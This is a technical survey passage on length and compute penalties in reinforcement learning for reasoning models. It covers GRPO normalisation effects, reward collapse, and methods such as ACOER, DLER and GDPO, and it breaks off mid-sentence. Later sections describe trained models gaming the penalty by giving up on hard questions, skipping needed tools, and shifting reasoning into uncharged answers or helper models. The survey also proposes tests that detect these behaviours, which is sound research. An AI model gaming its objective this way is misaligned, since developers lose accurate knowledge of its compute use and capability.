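A budget suits a developer with a fixed amount of compute, but the update can oscillate. In the running case, suppose the budget is 1,500 tokens and the charge is one-sided. When λ is below 0.15, the best policy reasons about both questions and averages 2,000 tokens. Just above 0.15, it answers the easy question at once and averages 1,025. No λ gives an average of 1,500, so λ hovers around 0.15 while the best policy switches back and forth. LACONIC's proof of convergence excludes this case by assuming that average length changes continuously with λ and that the step size is small. Real policies change gradually, which makes the swings smaller, and Liu and colleagues report that length stayed near the budget once training had settled. A developer should still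 compare several late checkpoints, because the last one may fall at either end of a swing.

The more serious danger is a budget that no policy can meet without losing accuracy. The update for λ contains no accuracy term, so λ keeps rising while responses are over budget, even if accuracy falls. In the running example, the best mixture of policies that averages 500 tokens gets 69% of answers right, compared with 80% at 1,025 tokens. LEASH shows the same effect on a real model. Tightening the 4B model's target from 12,000 to 8,000 tokens increased its accuracy loss from 1.0 to 5.5 points. A ceiling on λ limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. The developer can start with a generous budget and tighten it until held-out accuracy falls too far. This is still a sweep, but over budgets, which are easier to choose than values of λ.

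Difficulty rules depend on a success rate that a few rollouts measure poorly. If a model solves a prompt 30% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains at most one correct answer about a quarter of the time and at least four about a fifth of the time. The penalty on the same prompt can differ fourfold or more between visits. For ALP, most of this noise averages out. The Apriel-Reasoner rule also has a bias, because a correct answer counts towards its own prompt's success rate. With eight rollouts, s is at least 1/8 for any correct answer. On a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, a correct answer receives on average 17% of the full penalty, more than three times the share that the true rate would give. More rollouts reduce both problems, but for an orchestrator each rollout may involve running several large models.

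A low success rate can also come from problems that more reasoning won't fix, such as a faulty reference answer or an ambiguous question. In these cases, the reduced charge lets the model use extra tokens with no benefit.

Accuracy conditions can be triggered by a batch of harder questions even when the model hasn't changed. With 128 prompts, the choice of questions alone can give batch accuracy a standard error of up to about four points, so a rule that reacts to every drop would switch the penalty on and off at random. Averaging accuracy over several batches avoids this but delays the response to a real decline. A condition that requires accuracy to improve may never be met by a model that starts training near its best accuracy, although such a model often has the most redundant reasoning to remove.

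## How comparing rollouts in groups changes the penalty

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can make a penalty much stronger than λ alone would, and in some groups λ cancels out entirely. Both effects can occur whether λ stays fixed or changes during training.

### When λ cancels out

Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, in 900, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens. At λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens, the rewards are 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. Their standard deviation is about 0.0071, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. At λ = 0.001, the differences in reward and their standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, and the advantages come out the same. Answers of 999, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,001 tokens would also get the same advantages. (Software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation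 fails only when the rewards are almost identical.)

Suppose two answers are correct, at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and two are wrong. The penalty applies only to correct answers, with λ = 0.1 and token counts divided by a limit of 8,000. The rewards are 0.9875, 0.975, 0 and 0, and the two correct answers get advantages of 1.013 and 0.987, a difference of about 0.025. If all four answers were correct, two at each length, the advantages would be +1 and −1. The same 1,000-token gap would then produce a difference of 2, about 80 times as large.

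Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales accuracy and cost alike, so it keeps the trade-off between them the same within a group but changes how much each question counts. A group whose answers differ only in length affects the model's weights as strongly as a group in which half the answers are wrong, so the break-even rule no longer describes what training does.

The effect is easiest to calculate for groups of two, where the rollout with the higher reward gets +1 and the other gets −1. The table shows the running case with a quick answer of 50 tokens paired with a reasoned answer of 2,000.

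| Question and penalty | Quick answer scores higher | Reasoned answer scores higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct-only | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Hard, correct-only | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| Hard, every answer pays | 51% | 49% | 0% |

These figures hold for any λ between zero and 0.5 per thousand tokens. At λ = 0.001, the break-even gain is 0.002, so the model should reason about the easy question, where reasoning adds five points of accuracy. Training in pairs instead pushes it strongly towards the quick answer. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, training in pairs pushes the model slightly towards guessing on the hard question too, although reasoning adds 40 points there.

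The effect is weaker in larger groups because they are less often all correct. With sixteen rollouts, eight of each kind, 29% of groups on the easy question are all correct. At a very small λ, these groups still push training towards quick answers more than three times as strongly as the mixed groups push it towards reasoning. On the hard question, groups that are all correct or all wrong almost never occur, so training favours reasoning, as it should.

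*APR* (2026), which penalises only the text a model writes after settling on its answer, derives the same cancellation for all-correct groups. The cancellation was partial in its experiments. In two GRPO runs, the smaller of two weights gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length, so λ still had some effect, presumably through the mixed groups. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found a more complete cancellation when every attempt in a group of language-model agent rollouts had failed. Varying the weight of an extra prediction reward over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

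*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains how three popular algorithms treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO drops the division, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. With a compute penalty, total rewards differ even in a group where every answer is correct, so a developer who uses DAPO has to apply its filter to correctness alone. *APR* does this, and trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The drawback is that questions the model has mastered then exert no direct pressure towards shorter answers.

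Kassenaar and colleagues dropped the division for their discounted rewards so that small differences would stay small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives another reason to drop it, which is that the division amplifies noise. Other things being equal, when the variance of a question's rewards falls to a tenth, the minimum noise in its update rises tenfold. But dropping the division can also harm training. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. With standard GRPO, 76% of outputs had the right format, but none did without the division, averaged over five runs.

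### What causes reward collapse

In reward collapse, answers become very short and accuracy falls sharply. To find the cause, Lee and colleagues compared 11 reward designs and changed only the reward between runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. In their main series, a correct answer of ℓ tokens earned a bonus of 0.3 · (1 − ℓ/L), where L is the token limit of 8,192, and they varied the weight on a similar length term for wrong answers. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the original model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

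| Step | Correct-only, run 1 | Correct-only, run 2 | Wrong-answer weight 0.01 | Wrong-answer weight 0.05 | Wrong-answer weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
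| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01, and so did one of the two correct-only runs. Across all designs, Lee and colleagues report that all eight runs with such a length signal collapsed, compared with one of the six runs with correct-only or all-or-nothing penalties.

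They attribute the collapses to the group comparison. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a penalty on wrong answers pushes the model slightly but constantly to write less. In groups where every answer is wrong, only length differs, so it determines the whole update. With 16 rollouts per group, a model that solves a problem 20% of the time gets every answer wrong in 2.8% of groups.

As answers converge on one length, the advantages stay bounded, because the differences in length shrink along with the standard deviation. Lee and colleagues also say the advantages diverge to infinity, which is incorrect. A normalised advantage in a group of G rollouts cannot exceed √(G − 1), about 3.9 for a group of 16, and in Lee and colleagues' own worked case of two rollouts its size is always exactly 1. The problem is that tiny differences in length receive full-size updates. The limit may be looser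 for an orchestrator. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes software that normalises over all the steps in a group of rollouts, so with 200 steps, one step's advantage can reach about 14. The paper reports measured values between 5 and 9.

A more serious problem is the sign of the wrong-answer term. At the highest weight, the paper's formula gives a wrong answer −0.10 · (1 − ℓ/L). A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens scores −0.088 and one of 8,000 scores −0.002, so the formula favours longer wrong answers. The paper's analysis assumes it favours shorter ones, but the appendix that lists the exact formulas has the same sign. If the training code matches the formulas, these three runs provide no evidence about the effect of penalising long wrong answers.

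The timing of the collapses fits the printed formula better than it fits the analysis, because runs with higher weights collapsed later, as one would expect if the term encouraged longer answers. With only one run per weight, however, chance could also explain the order. The bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs share, is a plausible cause of all four collapses. In a typical mixed group, 1,000 extra tokens change a correct answer's advantage by about 0.08, but a wrong answer's by only about 0.003 at a weight of 0.01. Even the correct-only run that counts as stable had lost much of its ability on harder tests by step 1,200. It scored 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 55.3% for the original model.

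The classification of the other designs is also uncertain. GRPO-LEAD's listed formula gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, which makes it a correct-only design, yet it fell to 55.8%. The counts of eight and six add up to 14 runs, so some of the 11 designs must have run more than once. The clearest evidence against penalising wrong answers comes from a design that subtracts 0.3 · ℓ/L from the reward for every answer, right or wrong, and ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens.

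Penalising wrong answers for length does not always cause collapse. LACONIC, which adjusts λ to meet a token budget, also penalises wrong answers, but only when they exceed the budget. Lee and colleagues also found that all-or-nothing penalties were stable. They argue that when a penalty is flat almost everywhere, shortening a response further rarely changes it, so the model is not pushed to keep shortening.

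Several of the runs that collapsed had produced good models earlier. A design called ReCut scored 87.6% with 2,487 tokens at step 400, then fell to 65.6%. Saving checkpoints and testing them on held-out problems would have kept most of the reduction in tokens. Lee and colleagues also suggest using the share of groups in which every rollout has the same reward as a warning sign. This share stayed below 35% in stable runs, but in the runs that collapsed it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell.

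### ACOER

To prevent both kinds of collapse, Lee and colleagues propose ACOER, short for Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward. A wrong answer gets no length term. A correct one earns

1 + α · log(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/B)) / log 6

where ℓ is the length of the reasoning and α is the weight on brevity. The budget B is 85% of a moving average of correct answers' lengths, but never less than 512 tokens. An answer half as long as the budget earns about 70% of the maximum bonus.

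The weight α starts at 0.02 and can vary between 0.01 and 0.50. After a warm-up of 200 steps, it rises by 2% at each update while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% if average accuracy has dropped by more than two percentage points over 100 steps. If updates happen at every step, as the notation suggests, α can reach its maximum about 160 steps after the warm-up, so the low starting value keeps the penalty small only briefly.

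ACOER still divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, so α cancels in an all-correct group. Lowering α after accuracy falls therefore weakens the penalty only in mixed groups. The logarithm in the formula is also undefined for any answer more than 20% over the budget, a threshold only 2% above the moving average. The code must therefore limit the value in some way that the formula omits.

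On MATH-500, ACOER scored 88.4% with 2,134 tokens. GRPO with no length term scored 88.8% with 4,091 tokens at its best checkpoint, so the length reward accounts for a token reduction of about 48%, rather than the 62% measured against the original model. The results are less consistent across difficulty levels.

| MATH-500 level | Original model | ACOER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.7%, 2,814 tokens | 97.7%, 603 tokens |
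| 2 | 95.6%, 3,266 | 96.7%, 845 |
| 3 | 91.4%, 4,374 | 92.4%, 1,580 |
| 4 | 89.8%, 6,062 | 90.6%, 2,071 |
| 5 (hardest) | 78.4%, 8,404 | 74.6%, 3,986 |

ACOER solved one more problem at each of Levels 2, 3 and 4, but five fewer at Level 5. By the break-even rule, the trade at Level 5 is worthwhile if saving a thousand tokens is worth at least 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. On OlympiadBench, however, ACOER matched the original model's 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens, and on AIME 2025 it solved 11 of 30 problems, up from 9.

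These results come from one training run. One of the two correct-only runs also avoided collapse on MATH-500, and at step 1,000 it was close behind ACOER, scoring 87.8% with 2,571 tokens. It would take several runs with different random seeds to tell whether ACOER prevents collapse or avoided it by chance.

### When correct answers lose credit

Even a correct-only penalty can weaken the reward for being right. Peng and colleagues call one form of this the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose correct answers score 1 − λ · length and wrong ones score 0. If n of G answers are correct, subtracting the group's mean gives a correct answer

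advantage before division = (1 − n/G) − λ · (its length − (n/G) · average length of correct answers)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and those four average 2,000 tokens, the formula compares the length of each one with a baseline of 500 tokens. A correct 2,000-token answer is then penalized for 1,500 extra tokens, which cuts its advantage from 0.75 to 0.60 at λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens.

This follows from the objective, although Peng and colleagues consider the penalty excessive. A correct answer with a penalty of 0.2 earns a reward of 0.8, so it should have a smaller lead over a wrong one. Subtracting the baseline also leaves the gap between any two correct answers unchanged. GRPO largely undoes the dilution when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the dilution matters mainly for algorithms that skip this step. If all four correct answers took exactly 2,000 tokens, for example,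 each would have a GRPO advantage of 1.73 with or without the penalty.

Their method avoids the dilution by giving accuracy and length separate advantages, and it compares correct answers' lengths only with each other. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it averaged 68.5% accuracy with 4,908 tokens over four benchmarks, while an ordinary linear penalty, trained with a different algorithm, averaged 64.6% with 4,747. λ no longer cancels, because it multiplies the length term after normalisation. But the method still divides by the spread of the correct answers' lengths, so a one-token difference in a group with similar lengths can count as much as a thousand-token difference in a group with widely varying lengths.

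A long correct answer can even get a negative advantage, and the update then makes it less likely. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* notes that this is hard to avoid when most of a group is correct, because the advantages must sum to zero. With 15 of 16 answers correct, an average correct length of 2,000 tokens and λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens, any correct answer longer than 2,500 tokens gets a negative advantage. The paper therefore protects only a correct answer of average length from a negative advantage, and discards groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward.

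Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, protect every correct answer by limiting λ separately in each group. They first estimate the length at which the model is most likely to be right. If all answers have mean μ₁ and variance v₁, and correct ones have mean μ₂ and variance v₂, the estimate is

best length = (v₁μ₂ − v₂μ₁) / (v₁ − v₂)

This assumes that both sets of lengths follow a bell curve and that correct answers vary less. Correct answers longer than the estimate pay for the excess, and no other answer pays. The largest λ that leaves no correct answer with a negative advantage is then

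λ_max = (share of wrong answers) / (largest excess − average excess)

where the average covers the whole group. Suppose the best length is 1,000 tokens, three correct answers take 1,000, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens, and a fourth answer is wrong. The excesses are 0, 500, 2,000 and 0, so λ_max is 0.25/1,375, or 0.18 per thousand tokens. The longest correct answer then scores 0.636, exactly the group's mean.

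Hu and colleagues always use this maximum, so whenever the penalty applies, the longest correct answer has an advantage of zero and training does not reinforce it. On a hard question, that answer may use an approach worth keeping. In an all-correct group, λ_max is zero and the penalty disappears, although these are often the questions whose answers could be shortened most. Because λ_max grows with the share of wrong answers, it also counteracts difficulty-based rules such as ALP, which penalize length less when more attempts fail.

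With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, SmartThinker raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 60.7% to 61.9% and cut tokens from 9,980 to 5,169. A version with a fixed penalty weight λ cut tokens further, to 3,644, but accuracy fell to 57.5%. The fixed penalty was evidently too strong, but the comparison did not include a range of fixed weights, so it is unclear how a milder penalty would have performed.

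### Better optimisation, or no penalty at all

*DLER*, which gives no reward to responses cut off at a limit (here 4,000 tokens), puts the usual loss of accuracy down to poor optimisation instead of the penalty. The paper makes three changes to GRPO:

1. It divides advantages by one standard deviation for the whole batch instead of one for each group.
2. It raises the cap on how much an update can increase a token's probability. The old cap often blocked words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start new lines of reasoning.
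3. It discards questions on which all 16 rollouts score zero or all score one, and samples others in their place.

The change to the division has the largest effect on what λ means. When every group has the same divisor, the penalty for a thousand tokens is the same relative to the reward for a correct answer on every question, and the break-even rule applies again. In a test with DeepSeek-R1-7B, this change alone raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about three points at roughly the same response length. The filter addresses questions on which all rollouts fail or all succeed. Early in training, about half the questions had no rollout that scored, mostly because the answers ran over the limit. Later, nearly 40% had only correct rollouts, and without the filter the model settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

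The full method cut the 7B model's average length by 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on all five benchmarks. *APR* independently tested the released 1.5B model with a limit of 8,192 tokens and found it more accurate on all five benchmarks than the other shortened models, including *APR*'s own. The *DLER* paper also applied its training changes to three more elaborate length penalties, which gave different trade-offs between accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than cutting answers off.

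Even with good optimisation, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The paper attributes the drop to the public training data, which may be too easy for a model this strong. Merging part of the weight changes back into the original model restored the accuracy and kept a 46% reduction in length.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) drops the length penalty. The model gets three problems in one prompt, with a shared limit of 5,120 tokens, and is rewarded for the share it solves and for correct formatting. Long reasoning on one problem leaves fewer tokens for the others. The trained model also writes less when it gets a single problem.

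They compared this with an explicit penalty equal to the response's length divided by the maximum length, applied to right and wrong answers alike. Accuracy fell to zero whether a correct answer was worth 2 or 5. At a value of 5, a model that used the maximum length and solved a quarter of its problems would have scored higher than one that wrote nothing, so the collapse at that value was probably a failure of training rather than the best policy for that reward.

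The table shows how the four methods changed accuracy and length on MATH and the harder AIME. *DLER* used AIME 2024 and the others used AIME 2025. The starting models and test settings differ, so the table does not rank the methods.

| Method and starting model | MATH accuracy, % | MATH tokens | AIME accuracy, % | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACOER, Qwen3-1.7B | 88.8 → 88.4 | 5,553 → 2,134 | 30.0 → 36.7 | 13,298 → 8,922 |
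| SmartThinker, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 5,420 → 2,645 | 24.2 → 25.0 | 15,199 → 8,431 |
| DLER, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 84.3 → 87.0 | 5,500 → 1,652 | 29.8 → 34.4 | 16,916 → 3,551 |
| Batched Contextual Reinforcement, JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 91.4 → 87.6 | 3,099 → 1,868 | 40.0 → 33.3 | 8,482 → 3,173 |

Yang and colleagues' 1.5B model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 6.7 on AIME 2025, although they describe their method as consistently maintaining or improving accuracy. The AIME loss is only two problems out of 30. Their 4B model improved on all five benchmarks while using 16% to 32% fewer tokens.

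The papers disagree about why training collapses. Yang and colleagues conclude that explicit penalties are inherently unstable, but *DLER* trained successfully with several of them. Yang and colleagues' failed runs penalised every answer, including wrong ones, so they fit Lee and colleagues' warning better than the broader claim. The runs don't fully support Lee and colleagues' explanation either, because Yang and colleagues write their advantage without dividing by the standard deviation. If their code also omits the division, the division cannot have caused the collapse. *DLER* does not separately test a per-token penalty on wrong answers, so its success doesn't show that better optimisation would make one safe.

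The methods are more alike than their explanations. DLER and Batched Contextual Reinforcement both set a hard length limit and give no extra reward for shortening an answer that is already under it. ACOER and SmartThinker both apply no length penalty to wrong answers. Either approach avoids the designs that failed most clearly, which penalize every token of every answer.

### Normalising accuracy and cost separately

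Another way to stop λ from cancelling is to normalise accuracy and cost separately, then add the results:

advantage = accuracy advantage + w · cost advantage

Here w is the weight on cost. *GDPO* uses this method, then normalises the sum over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues designed it because GRPO loses information by adding rewards before normalising them. For example, if there are two goals and one of two rollouts meets neither, GRPO gives the other rollout the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both. Separate normalisation gives it twice the advantage for meeting both as for meeting one.

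Because the cost term is normalized within each group, w does not set a fixed penalty per token. Suppose a group has a short and a long correct answer, and a short and a long wrong answer. The correctness and cost parts of the advantage are each +1 or −1, so at w = 1 the short correct answer gets +2, the long wrong one gets −2, and the short wrong and long correct answers both get zero. These values are the same whether the lengths differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. The cost term also has its full effect in groups that mix correct and wrong answers, where ordinary GRPO would have kept it small.

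Liu and colleagues used an all-or-nothing length reward for staying within 4,000 tokens, and followed most of *DLER*'s training settings. When they trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, accuracy on the training problems began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with *GDPO*. The original model scored 29.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after *GDPO*. *DLER* had reached 34.4% from the same starting point, so a good result did not require separate normalisation.

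With the 7B model, reducing the length reward's weight w from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues explain that the length goal is much easier than the accuracy goal, so the model meets it first whatever the weight. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the share of long answers rose steadily as w fell. At w = 1, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the same change raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were over the limit.

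*Act Wisely* (2026) applies the idea to agents that call tools. A correct rollout earns an efficiency reward of 1 with no tool calls and 0.5 with one, and the reward keeps falling as calls increase. The method compares this reward only among correct rollouts, and ignores efficiency when fewer than two are correct. The same rule would suit an orchestrator if it measured the compute its agents use instead of counting tool calls. Two related methods are *LightningRL* (2026), which separates accuracy from speed in language models that write several tokens in parallel, and *DRPO* (2025), which keeps the learning signal from right answers separate from the signal from wrong ones.

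The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) record four attempts to normalise every reward separately. None beat a simpler reward that made the extra terms conditional on correctness, but one ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the failures are not all evidence against the idea. Still, the paper advises granting extra rewards only for correct answers, which is consistent with the best results in *GDPO*.

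## Other distortions and how to test for them

In reward collapse, response length and accuracy fall together, so the developer can see the problem in the training logs. A compute penalty can also do damage that average accuracy doesn't reflect, or that appears only in behaviour the developer doesn't measure.

### Giving up on hard tasks

Giving up can be the best policy under the objective, because on a very hard question even good reasoning may improve accuracy by less than the break-even gain. For example, if a model is correct 2% of the time when it answers at once and 15% of the time after 2,000 tokens, reasoning adds 13 percentage points. Giving up then scores higher if the break-even gain for 2,000 tokens is more than 13 points.

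| Objective | Return, 50-token guess | Return, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, every answer pays | 0.015 | −0.050 |
| λ = 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, only correct answers pay | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| γ = 0.9999 per token, no charge | 0.020 | 0.123 |

Charging for every answer favours guessing, even though reasoning makes a correct answer more than seven times as likely. The other two objectives favour reasoning because they don't charge for failed attempts. If a quick answer is almost never right, charging for every answer makes reasoning worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds the total charge. For a 10,000-token attempt that succeeds 5% of the time, λ has to be below 0.005 per thousand tokens.

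*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trains the small model Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO and charges every answer 0.005 per token, fifty times the rate in the running case. The returns in this table are calculated from the paper's accuracies and answer lengths.

| Test | Accuracy, %, before → step 50 | Tokens, before → step 50 | Return before | Return, step 30 | Return, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
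| GSM8K | 53.9 → 35.6 | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.147 | 0.175 | 0.209 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3 → 8.1 | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.334 | −0.177 | −0.117 |
| MultiArith | 97.8 → 83.9 | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.751 |
| SVAMP | 64.3 → 54.3 | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.443 | 0.479 | 0.460 |

On GSM-Hard, accuracy almost halved and the average return was still negative, so leaving every answer blank would have scored higher. The paper concludes that a length penalty on written reasoning is not enough, because shortening the answers reduced accuracy so much. But on GSM8K the return rose at both checkpoints, so training was improving the objective set by this λ. On MultiArith and SVAMP, which are easier, the return fell between steps 30 and 50, so there the shortening went past the optimum. The paper gives results for only one λ, and a smaller one might have kept most of the accuracy.

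Charging only correct answers weakens the incentive to give up but may not fully protect accuracy on hard questions. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) charges only correct answers, and charges them less when few attempts at a question succeed. Compared with plain GRPO, this method cut a 7B model's responses by about 36%, while its average score across four tests fell only from 69.6% to 69.2%. Scores rose on the easier tests (from 88.1% to 90.5% on AMC 2023 and from 93.4% to 94.4% on MATH-500) but fell on the harder ones (from 55.0% to 52.7% on AIME 2024 and from 42.0% to 39.2% on AIME 2025). A 1.5B model also lost 2.7 and 2.5 points on the two AIME sets. Each AIME set has 30 questions, so any one of these losses could be chance, but all four AIME comparisons showed a loss.

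Tan and colleagues also found that training can accidentally reward giving up. They give a score of −1 to a response that runs over the length limit and 0 to a finished wrong answer. If four of eight rollouts run over the limit and the other four are wrong, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1, as much as a correct answer would get in a half-correct group. To prevent this, they cap the advantage of wrong answers at zero. The general form of the penalty that Pardinas and colleagues use also includes a factor between 0 and 1 that a developer can set to reduce the charge for wrong answers, while still charging in full for responses that reach the limit.

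When a model gives up on hard questions, its logged responses to them shorten faster than its responses to easy ones. Wrong answers, which are normally longer than correct ones, may become shorter. The basic test is to compare accuracy and length at each difficulty level with those from a run that had no penalty. ACOER, for example, lost accuracy on MATH-500 only at the hardest level.

A second test shows whether the objective or the training makes the model stop too early. The developer takes questions that the model answers quickly and wrongly, and makes it reason for at least another 2,000 tokens before answering. If the success rate rises by more than λ times the number of extra tokens, stopping early lowers the model's score on the objective, so the training is at fault. If the rise is smaller, the objective rewards stopping early, and the developer can lower λ or penalise tokens only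 when the answer is correct.

### Avoiding tools that are needed

A model that can call tools may also give up by not calling them. *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a translation tool up to twice per response. The paper compared free use of the tool with three penalties, all at λ = 0.1. The flat penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every call. OTC, an earlier method, gives the highest reward in each group to the response that uses the tool most efficiently. The gated penalty, which the paper introduces, applies only when enough of the group's responses succeed without the tool. Each cell gives the score, then tool use as a share of the two permitted calls.

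| Training | Multiple-choice questions, widely used languages | Multiple-choice questions, low-resource languages | Mathematics, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.3%, 0% | 49.3%, 1.4% | 30.1%, 7.3% |
| Free tool | 82.3%, 77.2% | 76.0%, 66.2% | 62.8%, 92.7% |
| Flat penalty | 82.0%, 0.3% | 48.7%, 1.4% | 51.5%, 27.8% |
| OTC | 82.7%, 0% | 50.2%, 1.5% | 42.2%, 22.8% |
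| Gated penalty | 80.7%, 19.7% | 74.5%, 47.5% | 61.2%, 55.6% |

The flat penalty and OTC remove almost all tool use on widely used languages without lowering the score, but they lose nearly all of the tool's benefit on multiple-choice questions in low-resource languages. An evaluation that covers only widely used languages would miss this loss.

The objective doesn't justify this loss, because training missed a policy with a much higher return. The free-tool model averaged about 1.3 calls on these questions, so the flat penalty would have lowered its return by 0.13, to 0.63, while the model trained with that penalty earned 0.48. Lowering λ would not necessarily help. Jayarao and colleagues varied λ and found that every setting of the ungated penalties led to the same low level of tool use. If their training code divides by each group's standard deviation, the cancellation of λ in all-correct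 groups could explain this.

They attribute the failure to lucky answers. Even a model that can't read a question sometimes picks the right option, and the comparison within the group then penalizes the attempts that used the tool. The gate is meant to filter out lucky answers. Suppose a group has eight attempts without the tool, and the gate opens only if at least six of them are correct. If each has a 30% chance of being correct, at least one is correct in 94% of groups, but the gate opens in only 1%. If each has a 90% chance, the gate opens in 96% of groups. Because the gate needs attempts without the tool, it can't correct a model that already calls the tool every time.

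Other methods try to penalise only calls the model could do without. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises searches only on questions the model can answer from its own knowledge, and only those searches beyond the lowest number that has produced a good answer to the same question. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses GPT-5 Nano to judge whether each call was necessary, and gives the penalty for unnecessary calls a weight of 0.5. A call counts as necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer without it. That standard may be too strict for a small model, which can need a calculator for arithmetic that a stronger model does unaided.

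*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may stop a model from exploring tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. Qwen3-4B was at risk of this because, before training, it made only 1.4% of the translator calls it was allowed on low-resource multiple-choice questions. One sign of the problem is that tool use falls by the same proportion on tasks that need the tool and tasks that don't. A direct test is to force one call on each held-out task and compare the gain in accuracy with the penalty for the call.

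### Moving work to where it is free

If the charge covers only part of the computation, a model can reduce the charge by moving work to the part that isn't covered. At λ = 0.1 per thousand reasoning tokens, the charge for 2,000 reasoning tokens is 0.2. If the model moves 1,500 of those tokens into its final answer, the charge falls to 0.05 but the compute used stays the same. The model could also write its reasoning as comments in the code it sends to a tool, or delegate it to another model.

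*Translate-R1* shows how much uncharged work can grow. In its free-tool run, tool use on mathematics in widely used languages rose from 0.7% to 87.7% of the permitted calls, while the score stayed at 64.3%. The translator has 122 billion parameters and the model calling it has 4 billion, so charging only for the caller's tokens would miss much of the computation.

Answers can grow longer because a reward model favors length, so longer answers don't prove that a penalty has displaced reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a mixture of tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks scored by a reward model. With no penalty on length or reasoning, answers to the open-ended tasks grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, because the reward model gave long answers higher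 scores.

Their remedy was a penalty that depends on both lengths. It has two parts:

- If the answer exceeds the reasoning by more than 512 tokens, a penalty grows steadily and reaches −1 at a difference of 2,048.
- An answer of between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens pays 0.00025 per token, and a longer one pays 1.

Zeng and colleagues double the sum before adding it to the reward. For a 2,000-token answer after 500 tokens of reasoning, the penalty is about 2.3. If the model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning before the same answer, the penalty is only 1.0. This rule rewards extra reasoning, so it is not a compute penalty, and a model could lower its penalty by padding its reasoning. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and answers were shorter than in the run without it. They report only lengths for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the additional reasoning improved the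 answers.

Their experiment shows why a developer needs a run without the penalty to detect displacement. When displacement occurs, charged tokens fall relative to that run while answers, tool inputs or calls to other models grow. To test for it, the developer can count everything on the servers, including every model's prompts and outputs, and convert the total to FLOPs. If the charged part falls by 50% and the total by only 10%, most of the compute cut from the charged part has moved elsewhere. For a single model, the developer can also cap the length of the final answer during testing. If accuracy falls even though a complete answer fits within the cap, the model was probably still reasoning in the answer.

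### Losing helpers that work only in combination

An orchestrator may drop a useful helper because its output has no value until another agent reads it. Suppose one agent gathers evidence and a second analyses it. Each call carries a charge of 0.05. Together they raise the chance of success by 0.30, but either call alone adds nothing. If the orchestrator follows the first call with the second with probability q, the first call adds

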